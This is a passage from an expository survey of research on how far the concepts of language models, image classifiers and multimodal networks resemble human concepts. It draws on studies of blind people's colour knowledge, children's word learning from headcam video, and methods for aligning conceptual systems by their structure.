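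A model that always answers "oak" may still classify elms and palms as trees, so the census does not show that its category of trees is smaller than people's. The models are also less independent than the students. They learned from much of the same text, and many come from the same companies, whereas the students grew up in different places and remembered different trees. The result still matters to users, because someone who asks three chatbots for an example of a fruit will probably get the same one three times and may take this for independent agreement. Asking for something unusual helps only a little. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, durian and rambutan made up 78 percent of the answers.

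### Images

In the 2010s, two discoveries made researchers doubt that image classifiers recognise objects the way people do. One was texture bias, a tendency to label an object by its surface, such as fur or scales, rather than by its shape, as people do. The other was adversarial examples, pictures that a network labels completely wrong because of changes too small for people to notice.

Tiny changes to a picture can have such large effects because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a program computes a score for "toaster" by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results, and that the weights, ignoring their signs, average 0.1. Changing every number by 0.001, increasing it where the weight is positive and decreasing it where the weight is negative, raises the score by about 15. Deep networks are more complicated,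 but many small changes can add up in them in a similar way.

A classifier can also agree with people about ordinary pictures, but for different reasons. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) studied VGG-16, a 2014 network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. For each of 20 million sets of three pictures, they found the pair whose embeddings had the largest dot product and treated the third picture as the network's choice of odd one out. They then looked for the properties that best explained the network's choices, and did the same for people's choices.

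Representational similarity analysis gave a correlation of 0.55 between the network and people. Mahner and colleagues then compared the properties one by one to find what the two had in common, which the correlation does not show. Independent raters, who did not know which properties came from people, classified most of the human ones as semantic, such as being food. More of the network's properties were visual, such as being round or green, or a mixture of visual and semantic. The network also had properties for basic shapes like round, boxy and tube-like, so it had learned something about shape even if its answers were biased toward texture.

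Even properties that seemed to match human categories turned out to differ from them. One of the network's properties seemed to be about animals because its highest-scoring pictures showed them, but some other animals scored very low, while cages and wire mesh scored high. Animals in photographs often appear behind wire, so the network may have learned to use the wire as a clue, much like the classifier that recognises cows by the grass.

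To see whether this affected choices, Mahner and colleagues removed one property at a time and checked how much the predicted choice changed. In many sets of three, people and the network picked the same odd one out for different reasons. For example, people might leave out a hammer because the other two objects are food, while a network might leave it out because the other two are round. They would then choose differently among a hammer, a pizza and a long loaf of bread. So a network that agrees with people on one set of pictures may disagree with them on another.

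Mahner and colleagues found the same visual bias in four other networks, although it was smaller in CLIP, which learns from captions. In *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues found that the size and design of image models had little effect on their agreement with people, while the training data and training task mattered considerably more. The models represented food and animals well but did worse on objects associated with royalty or sport.

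Muttenthaler and colleagues closed part of the gap by using human judgements to learn a linear transformation of the networks' embeddings, leaving the networks themselves unchanged. Such a transformation can stretch some directions and shrink others. Suppose an embedding has one number for redness and one for being an animal. A red bird is at (1, 1), a brown bird at (0, 1) and a fire engine at (1, 0), so the red bird is equally far from both. If the transformation learned from people's judgements halves the first number and triples the second, the red bird is then 0.5 from the brown bird and 3 from the fire engine.

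A transformation learned from one set of human judgements also improved agreement on two other sets, so it did more than memorise the answers. This suggests that the networks already contained much of the information people use, but with the wrong emphasis. Such a transformation cannot separate a crown from a party hat if the network gives them the same embedding. The network itself would have to change. Mahner and colleagues cite later work in which bringing networks closer to human judgements also made them more reliable on unfamiliar kinds of data.

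Current systems that combine images and language are good at naming what is in a picture but can confuse similar things. In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) tested ten fairly small models on 1,222 categories, with five pictures of each. They asked four questions about each picture. For an aardvark, for example, they asked whether the picture showed an aardvark, and then whether it showed a cougar, a panda or stained glass. The best model answered all 20 questions correctly for 66 percent of the categories. It did best when the wrong answer came from a random category and worst when it was something people find similar to the right one.

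### How much people agree with one another

A machine cannot match human usage perfectly where people disagree. In the odd-one-out task, even the best possible prediction would be wrong about a third of the time. Some of this disagreement arises because people change their minds about borderline items, but some people do use a word differently from others, perhaps because they know different examples.

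Most of these experiments compare a model's ratings with the average of many people's ratings, which makes the scores hard to interpret. Suppose each person's ratings combine a part that everyone shares and an equally variable part of their own. The correlation between two people is then 0.5, but the correlation between one person and the average of a large group is √0.5, or about 0.71, because the individual parts cancel out in the average. A model with a correlation of 0.71 would be as close to the average as a typical person. One with a correlation of 0.9 would be closer than almost anyone, but it might not use words the way any particular person does.

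The results also depend on which people the models are compared with. Hong and colleagues' raters were Mandarin speakers between 20 and 30 years old, while the typicality ratings that Shani and colleagues used are about fifty years old. Some differences between those ratings and a current model's could reflect changes in what people own, eat and write about. If the students in Parikh's comparison had been Norwegian, most would presumably have named Norway as a country. Parikh expects that a broader group would have given even more varied answers, which would widen the contrast with the models.

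### Unfamiliar cases

A concept should also support conclusions about new cases. Padmanabhan and colleagues repeated a 2002 experiment on this, in which adults and children aged four and older learned that bears had a made-up property. People were most willing to conclude that a particular bear had the property after hearing "all bears", less so after just "bears", and least after "some bears".

Only two of the ten models identified animals and understood "all" and "some" reliably enough for the main test. Both showed the same order as people. They also represented "every bear" much like "all bears" internally, so they were not relying only on the exact words. The experiment used a new property but familiar animals, such as bears, so it does not show how the models would handle an unfamiliar kind of animal.

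An unfamiliar task can expose problems that ordinary tests miss. *Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) adapted a party game in which a player hints at a secret pair of objects by choosing from a fixed list. For a grapefruit and a tap, "about the size of a football" is the most accurate hint, but it also fits 468 of the 1,118 objects in the study. "About the size of a chicken egg" is slightly less accurate but fits only 231, so it may be more useful to someone guessing.

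Huynh tested seven language models under three scoring rules. In all 21 combinations, the models' choices depended reliably on which objects they had to hint at. But in 8 of them, the choices were no closer to either kind of good hint than random choices. A model can therefore respond consistently to something about the objects without responding to the property the researcher has in mind. Huynh has not yet collected answers from people, so it is unclear how much better they would do.

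Sorted by what researchers measured, the evidence looks like this:

| What researchers measured | Agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Internal geometry | Groups of embeddings roughly match everyday categories (Shani and colleagues), and overlap between units matches similarity ratings (Fedzechkina and colleagues) | Distances between single word vectors hardly reflect typicality, and image networks give more weight to appearance (Mahner and colleagues) |
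| Ratings and choices on request | Odd-one-out choices reveal similar categories (Du and colleagues) | Models rate animacy, emotion and socialness differently (Hong and colleagues) |
| Free use | Models mostly name things that people name too | They choose from far fewer answers (Parikh) |
| Unfamiliar cases | Two models extended a new property in the same order as people (Padmanabhan and colleagues) | Hints were often no better than random (Huynh) |

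Most of the experiments are in the first two rows, but people who talk to a model never see its embeddings and seldom ask it for ratings. They are more likely to notice a mismatch when the model produces its own examples or when a case comes up that they haven't discussed with it. A person and a model might agree on whether robins, penguins and bats are birds but use different criteria, and the person might discover this only when they disagree about a new animal.

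## What do the senses add to what words teach?

Someone who has watched penguins and a model that has only read about them may both call a penguin a bird, but for different reasons. Some of the difference could come from what the person has seen. Researchers can't erase an adult's visual memories to test this, so they compare learners who never had some of the senses. People blind from birth have heard about colours all their lives without seeing any. Text-trained models have no senses in the ordinary meaning of the word. Some other networks learn words from footage recorded by a camera on a child's head.

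### Colours known by name

In 1978, the psychologist Gloria Marmor asked students to rank 36 pairs of colour words, such as "green" and "gold", by similarity. Multidimensional scaling turns such rankings into a map on which similar items lie close together. For sighted people, the map is a circle that runs from red through yellow, green and blue to violet and back to red. Students blind from birth produced roughly the same circle. According to The American Scholar, people blind since infancy tended to swap a few similar colours, such as gold and yellow, and varied more in their answers.

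In *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, Shepard and Cooper (1992) ran a similar experiment with nine colour names and included people with several kinds of colour blindness. When participants ranked only the names, everyone with some colour vision produced the full circle. When the colour-blind participants ranked the colours themselves, their circle collapsed along the line from red to green. They knew that red and green are very different colours, although they could hardly see the difference, and had presumably learned this from other people.

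The totally blind participants did worse than Marmor's. All of them fell outside the range of people with normal vision, though some gave rankings like those of colour-blind people. But one participant, who could see only light and dark, came close to the normal circle. This person was in much the same position as Mary in her black-and-white room, and had still learned how the colours are ordered.

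The colour-blind participants ranked the colour names as if red and green looked very different to them, even though the two colours don't. A blind person or a language model that reproduces the colour circle therefore knows how colours are related, but the rankings can't show whether either has any experience of colour.

Blind people also know things about colour that go beyond similarity. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, examined how well blind and sighted people understand the colours of objects. According to the US National Eye Institute (2021), blind people knew that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. They also knew that two stop signs are more likely to match in colour than two cars. Someone can work this out without knowing either colour, because a stop sign has to be easy to recognise, while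 people choose cars in the colours they like.

### What animals look like

A blind person could learn that flamingos have feathers by being told, or could infer it from knowing that flamingos are birds. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tried to find out which happens more. They gave 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print. Participants sorted the cards by shape, skin texture and colour.

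If blind people learned mainly from descriptions, they should have agreed with sighted people most about whatever is easiest to describe. To measure how easy something is to describe, the researchers asked the sighted participants to describe their piles and calculated a score that is higher when people use the same few words.

| Animals sorted by | Ease of description | Correlation between blind and sighted groups |
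|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Blind and sighted participants agreed most about shape, even though sighted people's descriptions of it were long and varied. Sighted people needed only a word or two to describe their colour piles, such as "white" for polar bears, sheep and swans, but blind participants didn't sort the animals into any such groups. This is the opposite of what we would expect if blind people learned how animals look from descriptions, since the colours were easier to describe than the shapes.

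The blind participants' mistakes suggest that they had inferred their answers from the kind of animal. Nearly all of them said that pigeons have feathers, but 30 percent said that elephants have fur and half said that hippos do, which is a sensible guess because most land mammals have fur. In another task, participants chose which of three animals differed most in shape from the other two. Given a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference sometimes led to a better answer than sight. Sharks have scales, but 55 percent of the blind participants said so compared with only 20 percent of the sighted, because the scales are too fine to see easily.

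The evidence from colour is less convincing than the evidence from these mistakes. Colours are easy to describe, but sighted speakers have little reason to mention that a polar bear is white. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, replied that what sighted people say is of little help in learning the typical colours of animals. If so, blind people could have learned a lot from descriptions and still have missed the colours. Kim and colleagues also couldn't rule out an explanation, going back to Locke, that "white" is harder to remember as a fact about polar bears for someone with no memory of white to attach it to. But neither objection explains the mistake of thinking that elephants have fur, since presumably nobody had told the blind participants that they do.

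Sight seems to contribute most to distinctions within a familiar category. Blind and sighted people both knew that elephants and giraffes are taller than lions, but only sighted people reliably ranked giraffes as taller than elephants. Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2025), in *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, found a similar pattern when people judged how alike two things were. Blind and sighted people agreed less about birds, such as a crow and a dove, than about places, such as a swamp and a bay. Even so, the blind participants' brains had areas specialised for living things, much as sighted people's do.

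Touch can make up for some of what blind people miss by not seeing. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), blind and sighted people acted out the meanings of words without speaking. The blind participants gestured less often than the sighted ones for animals and for objects too large to handle, but just as often for things they could pick up. For "banana", for example, people in both groups might begin by pretending to peel one.

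People can also know what colour something is without using that knowledge. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them. Brain studies suggest one reason. According to *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* (2025), blind and sighted people both have a form of colour knowledge that comes from language, and sighted people have a second form that comes from seeing. A sighted person sorting fruit may rely on the second form without recalling any facts.

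### How colourful is an instruction manual?

Colour is easier to infer when somebody chose it for a reason. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked people how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. In each pair, having many colours helps one object do its job, for example by entertaining a child or distinguishing flavours, but is useless or distracting in the other.

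Blind participants estimated more colours for the fairy tale books and sweets, by as large a margin as sighted participants did. Their estimates correlated with those of a separate sighted group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Both groups explained their answers by what the objects' makers intended. One blind person, for example, said that fairy tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. Sighted people also mentioned things they had seen, such as colourful fairy tale books at home.

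GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered the same questions, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.50 with those of both groups. It justified its answer about manuals with the phrase "most I've seen", although it hadn't seen any. People write such things about manuals, so the explanation doesn't show how the model reached its estimate. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether it reasoned about what the colours were for or drew on the very large number of descriptions it had read.

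### Colour in models that learn from text

Large language models can correctly state some facts about colour that many blind people don't know. According to Hauptman and colleagues, GPT-4 gives pink as the colour of axolotls, a kind of salamander. In one study they cite, only half of the blind participants said that bananas were yellow. GPT-4 has no sense of sight either, so the difference probably comes from how much text it was trained on and how much of that text it can retain. Smaller models do worse, and sometimes give green as the colour of bananas. Writers mention a banana's colour more often when it is unusual, which also makes Ostarek and colleagues' objection plausible.

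The match between word vectors and the CIELAB colour map was an early sign that text contains information about the order of the colours. Later models can also answer questions about it. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, found that models' answers predicted people's judgements about six kinds of perception. They also asked GPT-4 to name colours from their computer codes, such as FF0000, which stands for red light at full strength with no green or blue. The model divided the same codes into different categories in English and in Russian, which has separate everyday words for light and dark blue. It had therefore learned something about how speakers of each language name colours, as well as how the codes relate to one another.

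People also associate colours with things that have no colour, such as justice. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 rate how strongly concepts, some of them abstract, go with 71 colours. Its ratings correlated strongly with people's. However, Mukherjee and colleagues describe GPT-4 as trained on images as well as text, while Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained on text only. OpenAI has published little about how it trained GPT-4, so results from the model are weak evidence about what text alone can teach.

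### Ratings of sight, taste and movement

In the broadest comparison, Xu, Peng and colleagues found that models fall short mainly on the sensory and motor side of concepts. They asked two OpenAI and two Google models to rate 4,442 words that people had already rated in two large surveys. Seven of the 18 scales, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is, didn't refer to a particular sense or movement. Six asked how much people experience the thing through each of six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state. The other five asked how much they experience it by moving the mouth, the rest of the head, the hands, the legs or the torso.

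The researchers measured how well individual people's ratings correlated with one another, then how well each model's ratings correlated with individual people's. Testing four models gave 28 comparisons for the first set of scales, 24 for the senses and 20 for movement.

| Scales | Comparisons in which the model showed no detectable shortfall |
|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | 16 of 28 |
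| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 |

All six matches for the senses and movement came from GPT-4. When the researchers compared whole patterns of ratings instead of single scales, the OpenAI models did much worse on movement than on the senses, while the Google models did about equally badly on both.

The test was easier for the models than it may seem, because a model that reproduced the average rating would agree with individuals better than they agree with one another. A match is therefore weaker evidence of human-like concepts, and a shortfall is stronger evidence against them. The models may have fallen short on movement because people seldom write about which muscles they use. People may mention that a flower smells sweet, but they rarely mention bending the torso to smell it.

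Xu and colleagues also compared the models they classed as trained on images, GPT-4 and Gemini, with their text-only predecessors, GPT-3.5 and PaLM. The newer models improved most on the scales most closely related to vision, as one would expect if images had helped. But they also differed from the older models in other ways, including the rest of their training, and the comparison can't separate these effects. They also found that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, did about as well as GPT-4, which is a reason to doubt that images explain the improvement.

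All the models in the main comparison date from 2023, and more recent work shows that low scores can be easy to raise. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts images. Its ratings of how much people experience things by sight correlated at −0.08 with human ratings, so the ability to process images was not enough to match people's judgments. The researchers then trained the model further on people's ratings of 2,358 English words. On words outside the training set, the correlation between the model's distances and people's, across all the senses and movements, rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

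This training gave the model ratings for several thousand words, but no new sense. It may have taught the model to apply what it already knew to a rating scale. For "shouter", the original model gave similar ratings to most senses and body parts, while the trained one gave high ratings to hearing and the mouth. Training on Dutch ratings also raised the English score, to 0.58, so the model hadn't just memorised words. But when the researchers trained it on questions and answers about the senses, its ratings hardly improved. The results fit better with a model that has learned how people answer a particular kind of question, though Wu and colleagues describe the change as a step towards more grounded representations.

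### Knowing about feelings without mentioning them

People who rate "art" for emotion have to think about emotion because the question mentions it. If they can say whatever comes to mind, they may mention a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, repeated an experiment of this kind with 21 language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model listed four things for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another model then sorted the answers into four categories:

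- perception and movement
- emotions and other internal states
- social life
- associations between words

For each noun, the researchers calculated the share of the models' answers in each category and correlated these shares with people's. No model had an average correlation above 0.37, whereas two groups of people would have had a correlation of about 0.97. Models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned emotions and internal states less often. They mentioned perception and movement about as often as people did, but for different nouns. In a second experiment, with different words and categories, the highest correlation was 0.33, compared with 0.91 for people.

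Yet the same models did much better when they rated words on scales such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, against an estimated maximum of 0.89. Larger models did better on ratings but not on free answers. In the census of one-word answers, too, what models knew did not reliably predict what they produced unprompted.

The comparison with people exaggerates the gap somewhat. The human figures are correlations between groups, whereas each model answered ten times, and a single person asked ten times might also differ a lot from the group average. But this doesn't explain why models of different makes resembled one another more than they resembled people. It is harder to say whether a lack of senses causes the gap. The nouns were abstract, and the clearest shortage in the models' answers was of feelings, which people know from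 having them but which novels also describe at length. Chlapanis and colleagues also found features inside some models that tracked categories such as perception, and strengthening these features made the models mention such things more often. The models therefore had at least some of the information but didn't use it as people do.

### Gavagai

The senses let a child find out what words refer to. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, and a local says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "animal", "white" or "dinner". The linguist can rule out some of these meanings by trying the word on a white dog or a brown rabbit and watching how people react.

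Quine thought other possible meanings would always remain. "Gavagai" might mean "attached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Whenever a rabbit is present, so are its parts and a stage of its life, so neither pointing nor seeing more rabbits can distinguish these meanings. Psychologists often use Quine's example to illustrate an easier problem, working out which of several things in view a speaker is talking about.

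One proposed solution to the easier problem is cross-situational learning, in which a learner keeps track of which things tend to be present when people use a word. Suppose a child has three experiences:

| What the parent says | What the child can see |
|---|---|
| "Look, a ball" | ball, shoe |
| "Here's your ball" | ball, cup |
| "Look, your shoe" | shoe, cup |

After the first example, "ball" could mean the ball or the shoe. After the second, only the ball has been present both times. "Shoe" is still ambiguous, and by chance "look" has occurred twice with the shoe and "your" twice with the cup. The child needs more examples to learn that "look" and "your" don't name either object.

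Adults and children can learn words this way in the laboratory. Critics doubt that it would work at home, where dozens of things are in view and parents often talk about something else. Psychologists also disagree about whether learners keep several possible meanings in mind or make one guess and drop it when it fails. Early computer models couldn't show whether the method works in real life, because researchers gave them tidy lists like the one above instead of real scenes.

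### Learning words from a child's view

Vong and colleagues tested the idea on real scenes in 2024. They trained a network on 60 hours of video from a camera worn by one child, so that it would match what people said with what was in front of the child. They used contrastive training, as CLIP does with pictures and captions. The network learned to match words with pictures from the child's life and with photographs of objects that were not in its training data. A 2026 follow-up with two more children got similar results, though the accuracy varied.

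In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) used far more data, 2,441 hours of video from 48 children in English-speaking homes. They paired each utterance with the frame nearest to its midpoint. A vision network with fixed weights turned each frame into embeddings for 16 regions. Training then adjusted the word vectors so that an utterance matched the best-fitting region of its own frame better than it matched other frames. The model ignored word order. To test it, they gave it the name of one of 60 common objects and had it choose the matching photograph from four.

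With a vision network trained on about 1.7 billion images from the internet, the model chose correctly 81.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The vision network had learned from the images without labels or captions, so the model learned to link "ball" to balls from the recordings made in the children's homes. When the vision network was trained only on the children's video, the model still did better than chance, given enough data, but far worse than with the internet images. The weaker vision networks could sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly, but they had trouble with the cluttered scenes in which the model had to learn the words.

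The amount of video mattered more than the number of children it came from. But most of what people said was of little use for learning nouns. A commercial model classified about 10 percent of the utterances as referring to something visible, and a comparison with human judges suggested the true figure was around 16 percent. When Frank and colleagues trained their model on only the utterances the commercial model selected, its accuracy rose to 88.8 percent. When they trained it on only the rest, accuracy fell sharply. Children don't have this kind of help, because the commercial model had already learned the names of things like cups and balls. A child might get similar help from noticing where a parent is looking.

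The model still learned something from the rest of the talk. After training on all the utterances, its similarities between nouns correlated at up to 0.31 with adults' judgements of how related the nouns are, higher than after training on the filtered ones. Word2vec, which learned from the same utterances without any video, reached 0.45. But the similarities learned from video still predicted people's judgements after the researchers controlled for word2vec's, so the words and the scenes carried partly different information about how things are related.

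These results show that an ordinary home supplies enough information to link many nouns with the right things, at least for a learner that can already see well. They don't solve Quine's harder problem, because a model that matches words with the best-fitting region of a picture might well link "rabbit" with a rabbit's ears and still choose the right photograph. Children may solve the problem by assuming that a new word names a whole object. The results also don't show whether the experience of seeing a ball adds anything to the information in the picture. If the model has no experience, this kind of matching doesn't require any, but a defender of Locke could reply that understanding a word involves more than matching.

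The model also learned at a different pace from children. At 4,000 waking hours a year, 2,441 hours is about seven months of a child's life. One-year-olds have been awake for longer than that but know few of the test words, whereas the model began to learn from small amounts of data. During their second year, though, children improve much faster than the model did as it got more data. The comparison is rough, because the model went through its examples 20 times in random order, and the figures for young children came from their parents' reports. Frank and colleagues suggest that children's memory, attention and grasp of what other people mean may improve as they learn words, so that they learn more from each new hour than from the last. The model's learning method and vision network stayed the same throughout.

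## Can one learner's concepts be translated into another's by their structure?

The networks that learned words from children's recordings needed people to say "ball" while a ball was in view. A learner that looked at things in silence all morning and listened to talk in the dark all afternoon would form two systems of concepts, one for sights and one for words, with nothing connecting them. But if cups were closer to plates than to dogs in both systems, and thousands of other items were also arranged similarly in both, the learner could try to work out which sight goes with which word from the two arrangements alone. The same method might translate between two people, or between a person and a machine, without any shared examples.

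### Three concepts and six hues

Suppose a person has concepts of cats, dogs and horses. On some measure of difference, cats and dogs are 1 apart, dogs and horses are 2 apart, and cats and horses are 2.5 apart. A machine has three unlabelled internal states, X, Y and Z. X and Y are 1 apart, Y and Z are 2 apart, and X and Z are 2.5 apart. There are six ways to pair the concepts with the states. For each pairing, the table shows the distances between the paired states and the sum of their squared differences from the person's distances.

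| Cat, dog, horse paired with | Cat–dog (1) | Dog–horse (2) | Cat–horse (2.5) | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Y, X, Z | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Z, Y, X | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Y, Z, X | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Z, X, Y | 2.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| X, Z, Y | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 |

Only the first pairing fits, so X corresponds to the concept of cats. If all the distances in both systems were equal, all six pairings would fit, and we could not use the distances to choose among them.

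Symmetry can cause the same problem in larger systems. If red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta sit at equal intervals around a circle, in that order, there are 720 ways to pair them with the hues of a second, identical circle. Twelve of these pairings preserve every distance. Red can go with any of the six hues, yellow must then go with one of that hue's two neighbours, and these two choices determine the other four pairs.

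One of the 12 pairings turns the circle halfway round, so that yellow goes with blue. Locke imagined this exchange, in which a marigold gives one person the experience that a violet gives another. Because the half turn preserves every distance, both people would judge the same flowers to be alike. A program that compared their judgements would pair one person's state on seeing a marigold with the other's and find a perfect fit. This would show that the two states play the same role in each person's colour system, but not whether the experiences are the same.

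Human colours are less symmetrical than this circle, so with real people the program might find a poor fit or pair the marigold with the violet. This assumes that the exchange doesn't change how similar the experiences are to one another, which someone who thinks such exchanges could be undetectable might deny.

### Working out all the pairs at once

*Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) presents a program called ABSURDIST to show that one can match two people's concepts by their links to other concepts, if one works out all the pairs together. Explaining the similarity of two people's concepts of tigers by their links to stripes had seemed circular, because their concepts of stripes would need to be matched too.

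The program gives every possible pair a strength between 0 and 1, starting near 0.5. It then calculates how much the other pairs support each one. For systems of equal size, the support for pairing concept q in one system with concept x in the other is

support(q, x) = [sum over all r ≠ q and y ≠ x of exp(−|D(q, r) − D(x, y)|) × strength(r, y)] / (number of concepts − 1)

where D is the distance between two concepts in the same system. In the example above, dogs lie at distances of 1 and 2 from the other animals, and so does Y from the other states. With all strengths at 0.5, the support for pairing dogs with Y is 0.68, while the support for pairing them with X or Z is only 0.55. The program strengthens well-supported pairs and weakens any that compete for the same concept. As the pair of cats and X grows stronger, it lends more support to the pair of dogs and Y, and the other way round.

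Goldstone and Rogosky tested the program on a system of points scattered at random over a square and a copy in which they had moved each point slightly, typically by about 0.3 percent of the square's width in each direction. The program paired every point correctly in fewer than half of the runs with 3 points, 74 percent of those with 5, and 92 percent of those with 15. With 15 points, a random pairing would be completely right about once in 1.3 trillion attempts. Larger systems were easier to match because each point had more distances to distinguish it from the others.

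Two people's concepts surely differ by more than 0.3 percent. With twice as much displacement, the program paired all 15 points correctly in only 17 percent of runs. The second system was also a copy of the first, so a correct pairing always existed. Goldstone and Rogosky did consider people who lack some of each other's concepts. In one example, Joan knows about truffles and John about morels, and both know about mushrooms, fungi and spores. The program paired the three shared concepts and left truffles and morels unpaired.

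Giving the program one correct pair at the start helped it match the others. In the difficult runs with 15 points, it got an average of 31 percent of the pairs right without this help. When the researchers gave one correct pair an initial strength of 1, the average rose well above 35.6 percent, the most it could have reached if only that pair had been fixed. Goldstone and Rogosky concluded that links to the outside world and relations among concepts strengthen each other, although philosophers usually treat them as rival accounts of meaning.

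### Sights, sounds and words

Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, looked for matching structure in real data. They built one system of embeddings from text, a second from records of which objects appear together in about 9 million photographs, and a third from records of which sounds occur together in about 2 million short clips. For each pairing of words with objects they tested, they calculated the correlation between the similarities among the words and the similarities among the paired objects. They knew the correct pairing, so they could check whether pairings with more correct matches had higher correlations.

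The correlation indicated how good a pairing was better when there were more concepts. The relation between the two was weak with 10 concepts, at 0.16, but rose to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. Mistakenly swapping two items of the same kind, such as a pear and an apple, lowered the correlation by an average of 0.16 percent, whereas swapping items of different kinds, such as a pear and a violin, lowered it by 1.31 percent.

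Even so, some wrong pairings had higher correlations than the right one, especially when there were few concepts. This happens when an item has a different place in each system. If writers treated foxes the way photographers treat rabbits, the best fit would pair the word "fox" with pictures of rabbits. Adding the sounds as a third system reduced the problem, as did choosing the words children learn earliest. Roads and Love suggest that children may learn these words first partly because together they form a distinctive pattern.

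The study shows that the information needed to match the concepts exists, but not how a child could find the match. For 300 concepts, the number of possible pairings has 615 digits, and Roads and Love only sampled pairings whose accuracy they already knew. Their main image system also came from labels such as "dog" and "car" that people and machines had attached to the photographs. These labels had already divided the world into the same items for both systems, and a learner without labels would have to make that division itself. The structures still matched fairly well in a further test that used embeddings from a network trained on unlabelled images, but the researchers again used a labelled collection to choose one picture for each concept.

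### Matching colours and translating text

*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita and colleagues, 2023) went further and searched for the pairing itself. People had rated how different two colours looked, for pairs drawn from a set of 93. The researchers asked two OpenAI models to rate the same pairs from the colours' computer codes. A program then looked for the pairing of the two sets of colours with the smallest total mismatch, much as in the last column of the table above. During the search, one colour could be partly paired with several others. Because the program could get stuck on a poor solution, the researchers ran it 500 times and kept the best result.

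The table compares each system with the average ratings of 426 people with typical colour vision. Random pairing would match about one colour correctly.

| System | Correlation of distances | Colours matched correctly, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| CIELAB colour map | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| RGB colour codes | 0.60 | 5 |
| 257 people with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 |

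The CIELAB map had nearly as high a correlation as GPT-4 but matched hardly any colours. Matching 93 colours depends on small differences between neighbouring shades, and a correlation can be high even when those differences are wrong. GPT-3.5 tended to confuse a colour with a similar one. The result for GPT-4 therefore shows much closer agreement than a correlation of 0.77 would suggest.

The experiment also bears on exchanged colours. The poor match for people with red-green colour blindness shows that a difference in vision can change the structure enough to prevent translation. But GPT-4 matched almost perfectly from codes alone. If it has no experience of colour, a close match in structure cannot show that two learners have the same experiences, or even that both have any. The results were also averaged across people, so they could not reveal a few individuals with exchanged colours.

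*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) reports that the idea also works for text, using networks that turn whole passages into vectors. Two such networks can give the same passage very dissimilar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of −0.03 in one test. The researchers trained a program called vec2vec to convert each network's vectors into a shared space and then into the other network's space, without telling it which vectors came from the same passage.

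They then gave the program new passages in batches of 8,192. For one pair of networks, the translated vector was closest to the right passage's vector 99 percent of the time. The right passage's average rank was 1.19, whereas guessing would give about 4,100. The translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with the correct vectors. An optimal-transport method, related to the one used for the colours, reached 0.70 but almost never picked out the right passage.

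Both networks had learned from text, and the test passages came from the same collection as the passages used to train vec2vec. The two networks probably have much more in common than a person and a language model do. How far the method could extend depends on whether learners with different senses and training still arrange concepts in similar ways.

### Do learners converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their embeddings converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from pictures and others from text. They argue that this happens because pictures and text both reflect the same world, and because the more tasks a network has to do, the fewer ways of representing the world work for all of them.

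Much of the evidence came from comparing nearest neighbours. Suppose an image network places a photograph of a cat closest to photographs of a kitten, a dog and a fox, while a language model places the photograph's caption closest to captions about a kitten, a dog and a lion. Two of the three neighbours match, so the overlap is 2/3. Averaged over many photographs and captions, this overlap was higher for more capable networks.

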